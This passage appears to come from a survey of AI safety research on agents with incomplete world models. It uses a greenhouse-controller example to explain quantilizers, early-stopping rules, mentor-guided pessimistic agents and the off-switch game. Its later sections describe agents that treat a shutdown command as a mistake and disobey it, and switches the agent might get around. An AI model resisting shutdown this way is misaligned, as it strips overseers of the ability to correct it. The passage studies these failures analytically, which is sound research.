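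They regard undiscovered states as less of a problem, because an agent that reaches a new state can start learning about it. But this assumes the agent can tell that the state is new. When mould arrives, the greenhouse controller's readings may look the same as before.

### Limiting optimisation

An agent that can't find out what is missing can still behave more cautiously. It can stay close to ordinary practice, stop at signs of trouble, avoid anything unprecedented, or let a person decide. Each rule relies on something other than the agent's own predictions for protection, and fails when that source is unreliable.

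Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) proposes limiting how selective an agent can be. The agent, called a q-quantilizer, starts from a base distribution over plans, such as the plans that growers normally make. It ranks these plans by its objective and picks one at random from the top fraction q of the distribution. With q = 0.01, it picks from the best 1 per cent of ordinary plans.

Let γ(a) be the probability of plan a in the base distribution. The quantilizer gives a plan in the top fraction a probability of γ(a)/q, and gives the rest zero, so its probability P(a) is never more than γ(a)/q. If c(a) is the harm that plan a causes, and harm is never negative, then

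Σ P(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ γ(a) · c(a).

The expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, or a hundred times when q = 0.01. Taylor also proves that no other way of choosing achieves a higher expected score with the same protection against every possible harm.

The proof doesn't require anyone to know what c is, so it covers harms that the model and the objective both omit. Suppose one in 100,000 ordinary plans would dry up the neighbours' wells. The quantilizer then has at most a one in 1,000 chance of picking such a plan. If one in 100 ordinary plans would dry up the wells, the bound is 100 per cent and offers no protection. The risk reaches the bound when all the harmful plans are in the top 1 per cent, which is quite possible here, since pumping more water raises the yield.

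Cross and colleagues see their results on imperfect objectives as a reason to consider quantilizers. An unlimited optimiser would choose the thin spike in the objective they constructed. If the spike covered a millionth of the base distribution, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would have at most a one in 10,000 chance of choosing it. The result that limited capability can be safer relies on a similar restraint, a penalty for departing from the starting policies.

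The bound gets weaker if the agent quantilizes each decision separately. With q = 1/2 and ten decisions in a row, a harmful sequence could become up to 1,024 (2¹⁰) times as likely.

The base distribution can also be less safe than the people it came from. Suppose the grower runs the borehole pump in half of all weeks but never in a drought, and the controller has no record of droughts. If the controller draws plans from the grower's overall habits, it will pump in half of the dry weeks too. Plans that were harmless when the grower chose them can do harm when the controller chooses them without knowing about the drought. The bound still holds if designers measure the harm of plans drawn this way, but they would underestimate that harm if they relied on the grower's own safety record.

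### Stopping early

Neth's chill optimisation guarantees that a decline in true utility will end, provided people notice the decline and can switch the agent off. Neth adds that even then they may have legal or institutional reasons to keep the agent running.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski et al., 2024) proposes a rule for when to stop optimizing the proxy, before the true reward starts to decline. The paper represents a policy by how often it leads to each combination of state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each combination, so both the proxy and the true reward can be drawn as directions in the space of policies. Suppose the designers don't know the true reward's direction but know that it is within an angle θ of the proxy's.

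At first, training can move the policy straight in the direction that increases the proxy reward. Once the policy reaches the limits of what is possible, it has to turn and move along them. Let α be the angle between the policy's movement and the proxy's direction, and let θ be the largest possible angle between the proxy's direction and the true one. The angle between the policy's movement and the true direction is then at most α + θ. While this sum is below 90°, the true reward must be rising, so training should stop when α reaches 90° − θ.

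The same geometry applies to the recommender whose proxy leaves out diversity and well-being. The angle between its proxy and true utility is 45 degrees, so the system should stop when α reaches that value. On the route from (2, 2, 6, 6), this happens at (5, 5, 5, 5), the best state for people. If the designers had allowed for an angle of 60 degrees, the system would have stopped as soon as it used its whole budget, with a true utility of 19.5 out of 20. If they had wrongly assumed 20 degrees, it would have continued until true utility fell to 18.1.

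The rule guarantees that true reward never falls during training, a guarantee chill optimisation can't make. But it requires a bound on θ, and a cautious bound can stop training before it has achieved much. The true reward must also be a function of the states and actions in the model. If the water table isn't in the model, there may be no true direction against which to measure θ. Chill optimisation doesn't have this problem, because the neighbours can complain about their wells whether or not the controller represents the wells.

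### Staying near the familiar

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that learns from a mentor, either a person or a policy known to be safe. The agent selects its world models in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their total probability reaches a chosen level, and then applies the maximin rule to this set. At any step it may hand control to the mentor, which lets it learn without risky experiments of its own.

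"Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism" proves that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, avoid causing an unprecedented event, even if its designers can't specify which events worry them. The agent can hand control to a mentor, and its performance approaches or exceeds the mentor's while the probability of handing over control falls to zero.

The argument depends on having a rich set of models. Suppose the borehole has never run dry. One model might predict that running dry would do little harm, and another that the reward would be zero forever afterwards. Both fit everything that has happened so far, so the data can't rule out the second. If the agent is pessimistic enough to keep the second model, it won't risk emptying the borehole. The robot using inverse reward design avoided lava for a similar reason.

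However, the proof assumes that the true environment is among the agent's models. A model in which some complicated event leads to disaster also tends to start with a low probability, so the agent must be more pessimistic to take it into account, and a more pessimistic agent relies more on the mentor.

An event in this theory is something that happens in the agent's own history of actions and observations. Running the pump for thirty days in a row is an event, but a fall in the water table that never affects the controller's readings is not. If the mentor has never run the pump that long, the agent may avoid doing so without knowing anything about groundwater. If the mentor did it once in a wet spring, the event has a precedent, so the theorem no longer applies and the agent may repeat it in August.

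### Deferring to a person

The agent can also leave the decision to someone who may know what it doesn't. *The Off-Switch Game*, by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017), models a robot that can carry out a plan, switch itself off, or propose the plan to a person who can switch it off. If U is the plan's value to the person and switching off is worth 0, a person who always decides correctly will allow the plan only when U is positive. Deferring therefore has an expected value of E[max(U, 0)], which is never less than the expected value of acting, E[U], or of switching off, 0.

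Suppose the controller thinks a plan has a 70 per cent chance of being worth 60 and a 30 per cent chance of being worth −100. Acting alone has an expected value of 12, while deferring to a grower who always decides correctly has an expected value of 0.7 × 60 = 42. Now suppose the grower makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad. The expected value of deferring becomes 42 − 72e, so deferring is better only if e is below about 42 per cent.

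The controller tolerates fewer mistakes by the grower as it becomes more confident in its plan. If it is 95 per cent sure that the plan is good, deferring is better only if e is below 8 per cent. If it is certain that the plan is good, any chance of a mistake by the grower is a reason not to defer. An agent with an incomplete model can easily be certain that a bad plan is good.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) shows how errors in the reward functions an agent considers possible can remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. Suppose every reward function that the greenhouse controller considers includes only yield and heating costs, and the grower presses the off switch because the neighbours' wells are running dry. None of those reward functions gives the grower a good reason to do this, so the controller treats the command as a mistake and has no incentive to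 obey. Simulated robots whose models were missing features disobeyed too often for much the same reason.

Carey argues that designers should look for systems whose obedience depends on weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small, verified module rather than of a whole prior and set of reward functions. Engineers could build the greenhouse's off switch to cut the pump's power whatever the controller calculates, but this works only if the controller can't get around the switch.

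Neth's *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025) gives two further reasons why an agent might not defer. First, the agent might not value learning. There is a proof that free information never makes a decision worse for agents that maximise expected utility, but it can fail for other agents. Second, the agent might value learning but doubt that the person's decision will reveal what the person really wants. Both are objections to relying on the agent's incentives, so they don't count against a switch that works without its cooperation.

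Even perfect obedience protects only against gaps in the agent's world model that the person doesn't share. If the grower has never heard of mould either, they will approve the misting.
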